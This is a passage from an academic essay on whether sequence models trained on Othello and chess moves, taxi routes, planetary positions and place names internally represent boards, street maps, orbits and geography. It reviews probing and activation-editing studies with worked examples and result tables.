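where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Each step brings the reading closer to the altered board. An edit to one layer was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit in each of the layers that followed.

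Li and colleagues compared the legal moves on each altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, so a board with eight legal moves was compared with the network's top eight. They counted both wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors, when the network was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.12. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. The network had never received a game that led to such a board, but the edit still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

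### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probe had performed poorly because of its labels, not because the network stores the board in a complicated form, as the results had suggested. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rule of enclosing the opponent's discs between their own. Nanda and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. It classified 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6% at its best. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe never exceeded 75%.

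A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then the product $c = mp$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose an activation stores $m$ and $p$, and a linear probe computes $w_0 + w_1 m + w_2 p$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two cases in which the disc is black require

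$$w_0 + w_1 + w_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_0 - w_1 - w_2 > 0$$

and adding these gives $w_0 > 0$. The two cases in which it is white give $w_0 < 0$ in the same way. No choice of weights satisfies both, although a nonlinear probe can compute the product easily.

The linear code also makes edits simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found directions for the discs that had changed colour in the latest move, and subtracting these changed the predictions.

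This complicates the test of invariance. A black disc that stays on e4 for ten moves is alternately "mine" and "yours", so the part of the activation that stands for it changes every turn although the disc does not. That part consistently represents who owns the disc relative to the player about to move, not the disc's colour. Such a property is not suspect in itself, since vision also locates things relative to the viewer. But a researcher who assumed that the network must represent colour would conclude that it lacks constancy. The researcher chooses the property $v(x)$ in the test, and here that choice determined whether the network passed. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

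### Two orders of moves, one position

The following games show what invariance and discrimination require in Othello.

| Game | Moves | Black discs | White discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 | c3, c4, d4, e4, e5, f5 | d3, d5, d6 |
| 2 | f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 | c3, c4, d4, e4, e5, f5 | d3, d5, d6 |
| 3 | f5 d6 c3 f4 | c3, d4, e4, f5 | d5, d6, e5, f4 |
| 4 | f5 f4 c3 d6 | c3, d4, d5, f5 | d6, e4, e5, f4 |

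Games 1 and 2 reach the same position, with white to move, by different routes. In game 1, black plays c3 and captures the disc on d4 along a diagonal, white plays d3 and takes it back along the column, and black plays c4 and captures it again along the row. In game 2, black captures it along the row first and along the diagonal later. If part of the network's state represents the position, that part should be the same after both games.

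The probe results make this invariance likely but do not test it directly. A probe with 99.6% accuracy gets about a quarter of a square wrong per board on average ($0.004 \times 64 \approx 0.26$). If it is this accurate on two games that reach the same board, its two readings can differ on at most about half a square on average. But the probe uses only the information in the activation that helps it identify discs. The full activations after games 1 and 2 may be quite different, for instance because the last move was c4 in one and c3 in the other. Invariance allows this difference because it concerns only the part of the activation that represents the board.

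A more direct test compares a network's predictions after two different openings that lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the network trained on synthetic games makes the same predictions after both openings, while the one trained on championship games mostly does not.

However, games 1 and 2 share more than their final position. Each player also places discs on the same squares in both: black on f5, c3 and c4, and white on d6 and d3. A network that recorded only who placed each disc, ignoring captures, would therefore be in the same state after both games, as would one that represented the board. Games 3 and 4 can distinguish these networks because each player places discs on the same squares in both games, but d5 and e4 end up with different owners. The legal moves also differ, since black can play e6 only after game 3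 and d3 only after game 4.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this rival goes. Garg trained predictors that had no access to the network and received only simple facts about each square, including who had placed a disc there and how many moves ago. They never computed a capture. They still classified about 80% of squares correctly, partly because empty squares are easy. Garg calls this score the floor and asks what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

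$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is below the floor, so a record of placed discs could explain everything it found. A nonlinear probe for the same labels covered 45% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right about 99% of squares and covered 92% of that distance. This code therefore reflects captures as well as placed discs.

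### Many local rules

Garg points out that a predictor that guessed captures by rules of thumb would raise the floor. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board in roughly this way. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) describe a rule in the early layers for four squares in a line. If the last move was a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, the rule shifts b4, c4 and d4 towards belonging to the player who moved. It does not check who owned b4 and c4 before, so it is sometimes wrong, and the network then takes more layers to find the correct owner.

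Lin and colleagues also studied how the network gets from the board to the next move. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the far end. They found 610 individual neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of the patterns. Their best guess is that the network uses a large collection of independent rules rather than a compact algorithm for Othello.

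Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly each neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then switched off the neurons that detect a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must support it too.

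Commenters on the LessWrong report gave two reasons to doubt that a large collection of local rules is grounds for denying that the network represents the board. One observed that an ordinary program for checking moves also performs a long series of local checks, and that running it on a parallel machine would hide the order that makes it look like an algorithm. Another pointed out that the network cannot replay a game move by move. At each move it would need the finished board from the move before, but that board becomes available only in the later layers, too late for the early layers to use. Replaying a long game takes up to 60 steps in sequence, and the network has eight layers, so it has to combine partial results, many of them provisional.

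As the a4 example shows, the rule and the board sometimes disagree. When they do, the state in an early layer follows the rule, while the state in a later layer follows the board. By the standard for rival targets, the early state is better described as tracking a local pattern in the moves, and the later one as tracking the position.

### Where the board code is used

Whether the network uses its board code depends on its size, the layer and the stage of the game. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. Even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could recover much of the board from it. But editing the board code in one-layer networks did not change their predictions accordingly, whereas a four-layer network did use its code. In the full eight-layer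 network, edits to the middle layers had the largest effect. Edits to the last two layers had none, apparently because the network had already used the board code by then, although the probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer.

Late in the game, the network may also take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network had identified all the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the network often identified the moves at an earlier layer. The researchers suggest that simpler features may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Yet edits to the board code still worked in this phase, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently has several ways to find a legal move, including using the board code.

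The network is also least reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summed the probability it gives to all illegal moves. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. That is compatible with the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the most probable move. Cao and colleagues also fed the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish the illegal moves from legal ones, and moves to an occupied square from moves that capture nothing. The activations thus carry information about the rules as well as the position, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses it.

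### Other networks and chess

Most of these results come from one small network trained on one game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs and sizes on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, each model had an error rate below 0.1% when predicting the next move. The error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

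Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a transformation that would map one model's activations onto another's. On the synthetic games, the similarity after this mapping was between 73% and 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes. This seems too generous, because the method compares the networks only with one another and not with the board, so a high score could mean that they share a record of placed discs. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. After that much training on synthetic games, between 27% and 38% of the moves they proposed were illegal, so what they shared was not an accurate board.

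*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides better evidence that the finding extends beyond Othello. The championship version of Othello-GPT had a much poorer board code than the synthetic one, which raised the question of whether such codes develop only in networks trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few championship games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, input one character at a time in standard chess notation. A 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not repeating memorised games, since all 100 games in a sample of its play differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

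Karvonen's probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in two colours. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the written moves. If this removes the piece from the network's representation of the board, the network's moves should be legal on a board without that piece. They were legal 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

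Invariance is less straightforward in chess than in Othello. Two games can put the same pieces on the same squares and still allow different moves, because a king that has moved and returned may no longer castle. Human players also differ in style and strength, so earlier moves help to predict later ones even when the position is known. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that language models playing chess rely on the course of the game and not only on the current position. This doesn't show that they fail to represent the position, as long as the part of their internal state that represents it does not depend on the moves that led to it.

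General-purpose language models also carry some of this information. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes 737 linear probes trained on a Qwen and a Mistral model as the models read chess games without additional training. The probes did much better than chance on both models, but considerably worse on Mistral than on Qwen.

### Is there a board behind the moves?

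The networks in the best-studied cases compute the position and use it. It is less clear whether this means they represent anything beyond their input. Constancy is an achievement in vision because the same stimulus can have different causes, whereas a list of Othello moves fits only one board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses chess because the moves define the position exactly, and Garg can set the highest possible probe score at 100% for the same reason. The network has a great deal to calculate, but it does not have to choose between possible boards. In this respect Othello resembles judging distance from the angles of the two eyes, which Ganson and colleagues do not count as constancy.

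The moves determine the board only together with the rules, which the network is not given. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games that differ in their starting position, their legal moves or the way discs change colour, and writes the board as $B(s, g)$, a function of the moves $s$ and the game $g$. The same sequence of moves can be legal in two of these games and lead to different boards. Othello-GPT gets the right board because it has learned to assume the standard rules, much as the visual system assumes that the light is even.

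The answer only partly succeeds. Every game in Othello-GPT's training followed the same rules, so the network never had to handle a change in them. Balthazar's objection about animals that evolved under a single illumination therefore applies to it. A network trained on several games at once would be a better case, because it would have to infer from the moves which game was being played, and this would remain uncertain for some openings.

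A further difficulty is that nobody played the synthetic games; a program printed legal moves without any discs or board. The toad's images are caused by real worms, but there seems to be no corresponding object that caused the move sequences given to Othello-GPT.

The usual reply is that the board is the hidden structure that generates the data. To print only legal moves, the program had to track the position, or something equivalent, and the position determined which moves it could print next. In this sense the board caused the tokens, even though it existed only in a computer's memory. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this view, treating the game's dynamics (how each move updates the board) as the system that the network comes to model.

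This reply seems right, but the words "or of something equivalent" limit what it can establish. A program would have printed the same games if it had stored "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, or if it had used a mirror image of the board and translated the squares back. The games therefore give no evidence for one of these descriptions over another. At most, the network's state is about a structure that they all share.

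In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a more sceptical objection: any model that efficiently predicts the output of a complex process must contain variables that correlate with those of the process, and this correlation does not make the variables about anything. They answer that a state must also play a causal role in the system's success to be about something, a requirement close to Harding's condition of use. The edits to Othello-GPT's activations are good evidence of such a role, but they do not show whether the state is about the board or about the set of move sequences that lead to it, since a state about either could play this role.

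The edits to impossible boards are better evidence on this point, because no legal game leads to such a board. The set of sequences that lead there is empty, which makes it the same set for every impossible board. Yet the network predicted different moves for different impossible boards, and nearly always the right ones, so its state can't be about the set of games that lead to the whole position. A weaker version of the rival view is still possible, in which one part of the state is about the games that leave e6 black, another about the games that leave e5 white, and so on for each square. Each of these conditions is met by some games, even if no game meets them all.

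The human players in the Othello championships and on Lichess chose their moves because of the positions they saw, so their games are causally connected to real boards. However, the Othello network trained on championship games encodes the board less well than the one trained on synthetic games, so it has the weaker claim to represent the board despite its better causal connection. Karvonen's chess network has this connection and also encodes the board well, but in chess, as in Othello, the moves determine where every piece stands, so there is no ambiguity to resolve.

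Karvonen's network also seems to track how good the players are, although the moves are only uncertain evidence of this because strong players sometimes make weak ones. A linear probe distinguished players with Elo ratings, the standard numerical measure of chess strength, below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then computed the average difference between activations from games by strong and weak players, and used such differences to change the network's play. Subtracting the direction for skill cut the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%.

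A player's strength is a better candidate for a distal property than the position of the pieces, because it belongs to a person and the text does not determine it. But the network might instead represent the quality of the moves in the record. One of Karvonen's experiments distinguishes the two, although he did not design it for this purpose. When the network continued from positions reached by 20 random moves, its win rate dropped to 16.7%. Adding the direction for skill raised it to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after random moves the network predicts the game as if the players were weak, but no weak players had made those moves. The network's state may represent the quality of the moves, or it may represent the players' strength, in which case the random moves produced an illusion.

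## Street maps in a model trained on taxi routes

A list of turns such as "north, north-east, east" records a taxi ride much as a list of moves records a game of Othello. Locating the taxi requires the starting point and the street map, but the list doesn't contain the map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and four colleagues trained text-only models on millions of such lists for Manhattan. They concluded from the routes the models produced that none of them had learned the map. In 2026, other researchers found an accurate map in the activations of the best of these models.

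### Three kinds of route

Vafa's team used records of taxi rides from early 2014 and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street runs from one intersection to the next. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination, a series of turns in eight compass directions and a marker for the end of the ride. There were three training sets:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route for each recorded ride (2.9 million sequences, 120 million tokens).
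- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic (31 million sequences, 1.7 billion tokens).
- Random walks: random turns from a random start (91 million sequences, 4.7 billion tokens).

The shortest-path model had 89.3 million weights and the other two had 1.5 billion each. The models gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for starts and destinations that had not been paired in training. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible in 97% of cases, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were the shortest on one of the altered maps. The most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, compared with 3% for an untrained network. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy model and 99% for the third, compared with 10% for the untrained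 network.

A high share of legal turns is weak evidence that the model has learned the street map, however. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. The difference between two positions may affect which moves are legal only many moves later.

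### Compression and distinction

The researchers therefore compared whole continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01. Compression measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state, meaning the same current intersection and destination. Distinction measures whether the accepted continuations differ in the right way after routes that lead to different states.

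As an invented example, take six intersections in two rows, with 1, 2 and 3 in the north and 4, 5 and 6 directly below them. All streets are one-way, running east or south, and every ride goes from 1 to 6. Suppose a model gives these probabilities and always ends the ride after three turns:

| Turns so far | Current intersection | Next turns above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| east | 2 | east 0.50, south 0.45, north 0.03, west 0.02 |
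| south | 4 | east 0.99 |
| east, east | 3 | south 0.99 |
| east, south | 5 | east 0.99 |
| south, east | 5 | east 0.95, south 0.04 |

To measure compression, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one route. The pair of routes scores 1 if the model also accepts all 30 after the other route, and 0 if it rejects any. Here, "south, east" and "east, south" both lead to intersection 5. The model accepts "south" after the first route, although no street runs south from there, and rejects it after the second. The pair therefore scores 0 if at least one sample begins with "south". Each sample has a 4% chance of doing so, which makes the chance of at least one in 30 $1 - 0.96^{30}$, or about 71%.

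The distinction test compares routes that lead to different places, such as "east", which leads to 2, and "south", which leads to 4. The shortest continuations that are legal from 2 but not from 4 are "south" and "east, south". Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. The model does this for "south" but accepts "east, south" after both routes, so its recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct. The shortest continuations it accepts only after the first route are "south", "north" and "west". Only "south" is legal from 2 and illegal from 4, so its precision is 1/3.

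If $q(x)$ is the state that route $x$ leads to and $L(x)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts after it, perfect scores require

$$q(x) = q(x') \Rightarrow L(x) = L(x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(x) \neq q(x') \Rightarrow L(x) \neq L(x')$$

where the differences must also be the correct ones. These are the invariance and discrimination tests, with the model's continuations $L(x)$ in place of its internal state $s(x)$.

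### The scores and the map

The researchers also applied both measures to the two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
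| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model tells different states apart almost perfectly, but it often treats two routes to the same state differently. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it treated such routes alike every time (100% compression), so the differences appear in later turns.

To draw the map implied by a model's routes, the researchers sampled 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. For the random-walk model, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. Even with these additions, the program could not fit 1,987 of the routes onto any map that met its limits on the length and number of streets. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and introduced random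 mistakes into about 20% of them, the same share that the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn or, in the adversarial version, with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

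| Training data and detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
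| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

When 10% of moves in Othello were replaced at random, the model trained on championship games produced valid games 5% of the time, while the model trained on synthetic games did so at least 96% of the time in every condition.

General-purpose language models of the time also scored poorly on compression and recall. The researchers gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but it scored 0.21 for compression. Across the eight models, compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and recall scores from 0.18 to 0.57.

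### An accurate map with unreliable routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides that had reached it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. In layer 18, these directions identified the current intersection on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

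To test whether the model uses its representation of location, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns to reach it. When the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted the activation direction representing that intersection and added the one representing the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers used directions for random intersections.

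The evidence that the model represents streets is somewhat weaker. The researchers added the direction for an intersection, input a turn and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3%.

Overlap between the model's representations of intersections can explain why it uses streets that do not exist. The model's activation has 1,600 dimensions, but most of the variation among its directions for more than 4,500 intersections fits into 244 of them, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal for the true intersection weakened sharply when a taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns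 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in rides like the ones used to draw the map.

The comparison with random mistakes rules out errors scattered evenly over the routes, but not errors that occur mainly on long rides, where the model loses track of its position even though its map may be correct.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar explanation for the low compression score, which depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride was. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes. When they moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the activations still indicated the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions.

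Probes and output measures can disagree because a probe reads the model's state at one point in the ride, while an output measure such as compression also depends on what the model does with that state over the following turns. A model can therefore pass the invariance test at one intersection and still fail the compression test because it loses track of its position ten turns later. A system can also do well on output measures without an internal model of the world. Li and colleagues, who define a world model by a network's internal states, point out that a program could predict noughts-and-crosses boards perfectly from a lookup table without any model of the game.

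Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the model has a good map, but they have only partly shown that it fails because it loses its position. When they added the direction for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, about a third of the way to a perfect score, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Either the edit only partly restores the position, or something else also causes failures.

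For the other two taxi models, outputs and activations agree. The same method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in a shortest-path model and 17.1% in a noisy one. The earlier probe did much better on these models, but it was scored on the share of examples it got right, a less demanding standard. Both models do represent the direction of the destination, which may help them find short routes without an accurate map.

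The state seems to represent more than the set of legal turns at an intersection, although in the random-walk model, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. There are only 104 sets of legal turns, and the state distinguishes thousands of intersections. The edits also changed which turn the model took to reach a particular destination, which a list of legal turns would not determine.

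The map also has a better causal connection to the world than the board in the synthetic Othello games. No taxi drove the random walks, but the program that generated them used a map of real streets.

Other researchers have tried to improve the models by changing how they are trained. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. With ordinary next-token prediction, compression was 0.65, and 85% of rides were valid with random detours at 75% of turns. Training a model to predict its own next activation as well raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training models to predict several tokens at once, but Teoh and colleagues found no such gain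 (0.64). The 2026 paper also reports more robustness to detours, but only at a detour rate of 1%, which the original random-walk model already handled almost perfectly.

### How much inconsistency a constancy standard allows

Human vision is subject to illusions and under-constancy, so it would fail a test that allowed no errors. A standard based on human vision therefore has to allow some inconsistency in a language model.

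The compression test is strict, because a single mismatch fails the pair. Suppose that each of the 30 sampled continuations has 30 turns and that mismatches occur independently. A model would then fail half of all pairs if only about one turn in 1,300 was acceptable after one route but not after the other.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the random-walk model scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall, which looks much more like a map with some errors. The shortest-path model scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29. Lowering it further to 0.000001 makes the random-walk model accept so much that its compression rises to 0.99 but its recall falls to 0.11. Vafa's team concludes that all three models are incoherent at every threshold. This seems right for the two trained on shortest paths but too harsh for the random-walk model.

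The conditions under which a model fails matter more than the number of failures. The detour results suggest that the shortest-path model loses track of the taxi's location after a single detour. Its training rides average about 41 tokens, so at a detour rate of 1%, roughly a third of rides would include a detour, and the share of valid rides fell by about that much. After a detour the taxi was still at an ordinary Manhattan intersection, so a state that goes wrong whenever the route there is unusual does not have constancy for location.

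The random-walk model fails mostly in situations that were very rare in its training, which makes its failures more like an illusion under odd lighting. Any failure could be blamed on unusual conditions, so that explanation needs independent support. It has some here, because the activations usually still indicated the right intersection, and strengthening that signal reduced the errors.

These results also fit Balthazar's point that the stimulus must have varied during selection. Random walks reach the same intersection by many more routes than shortest paths do. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since the noisy shortest-path model was as large as the random-walk model but did no better than the small model. The amount of data may have contributed. Of the two Othello networks, the one trained on random games was likewise more consistent.

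### Inductive bias and the orbits of planets

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model learns new tasks. In their inductive-bias probe, they train the model further on a small task whose answers depend only on the state, then examine how it generalises. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on 100 examples and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples. If the model generalises according to the board, it should give the same answer for games that reach the same board and often give different answers for games that reach different boards.

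These tests again measure invariance and discrimination, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). They depend only on which games share a board, so it doesn't matter whether the network stores "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". One network of the same type as Othello-GPT chose a legal top move 99.9% of the time, but scored 0.70 for invariance and 0.62 for discrimination. An untrained network did at least as well, with 0.71 and 0.84.

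The trained network was worse at telling apart boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that it generalises partly from the set of legal moves, which might be expected of a network trained to predict moves.

The network may still use the board when it plays. Its activations contain many kinds of information, and training on a new task with 100 examples may draw on whichever kind is easiest to learn from. Training on Othello games raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on a larger task that depended on the board, deciding which colour had more discs.

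The best-known experiment in the follow-up concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

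where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was Newton's. A simple method that was given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

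Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how coordinates were tokenized. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input indicated which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly from the model's vectors for these tokens ($R^2$ = 0.86). Without accurate positions, a model can't compute accurate distances or forces.

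Liu and colleagues then trained new models on the numerical coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions a model could use. When models could use only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). Models that could use more past positions also made better predictions. They seem to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and continue along it.

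Liu and colleagues argue that only the force-based model captures the mechanism behind the orbits. But the shape of an orbit is as much a fact about the planet as the force on it, so a model that lacks Newton's law may still represent the planet's motion. As with "black" and "mine" in Othello, the result depends on which property the researcher looks for. The probes do not show that the models use either the force or the shape. Nor can either property show whether a model represents the planet or only the record of its positions. In these simulations the sun's pull depends only on distance, so the listed positions determine both the force and the ellipse, just as a list of moves determines an Othello board.

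## Coordinates and dates read from the names of places and people

Unlike the taxi models, which learned from routes through a single city, the models Gurnee and Tegmark examined had learned from ordinary text. They gave these models little more than names, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and used linear probes to extract a recognisable map of the world and a rough timeline of history from the activations. Statistics about which words occur together yield less precise versions of both, so researchers disagree about what the more precise versions add.

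### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark used three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and six smaller models from Pythia, a family of open models for research. They compiled three sets of places and three sets of dated items. The world set contains places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The dated sets are historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books that date from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

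The table gives results for linear probes on names that were not in the probes' training data. For each name, the error is the share of other names whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the error when the training data left out the name's whole block (its country, state, borough, century, decade or year).

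| Dataset | Names | R², 7B | R², 70B | Error, 70B | Error, 70B, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
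| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones.

Asking for the latitude and longitude of a place gave about the same scores as giving its name alone. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

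Some names also reveal the location. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province in their names, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's own token, but attention can still carry information from "Iowa" to the end of the name.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise an important objection. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country and no information about where the countries lie. Let $f_c$ be 1 if a place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{y}_c$ be the average latitude of that country's places. A linear probe could then compute

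$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, f_c$$

and put every place at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the map from the coordinates in its training data, and the model would contain only a list of countries.

An invented example shows how well this can score. Suppose three countries have two towns each. One predictor gives every town the average latitude of its country. Another gets the distance between the two towns in each country exactly right but puts the northern and southern countries 15 degrees too close to the middle one.

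| Town | True latitude | Country average | Right spacing, countries misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 64 | 60 | 49 |
| North 2 | 56 | 60 | 41 |
| Middle 1 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
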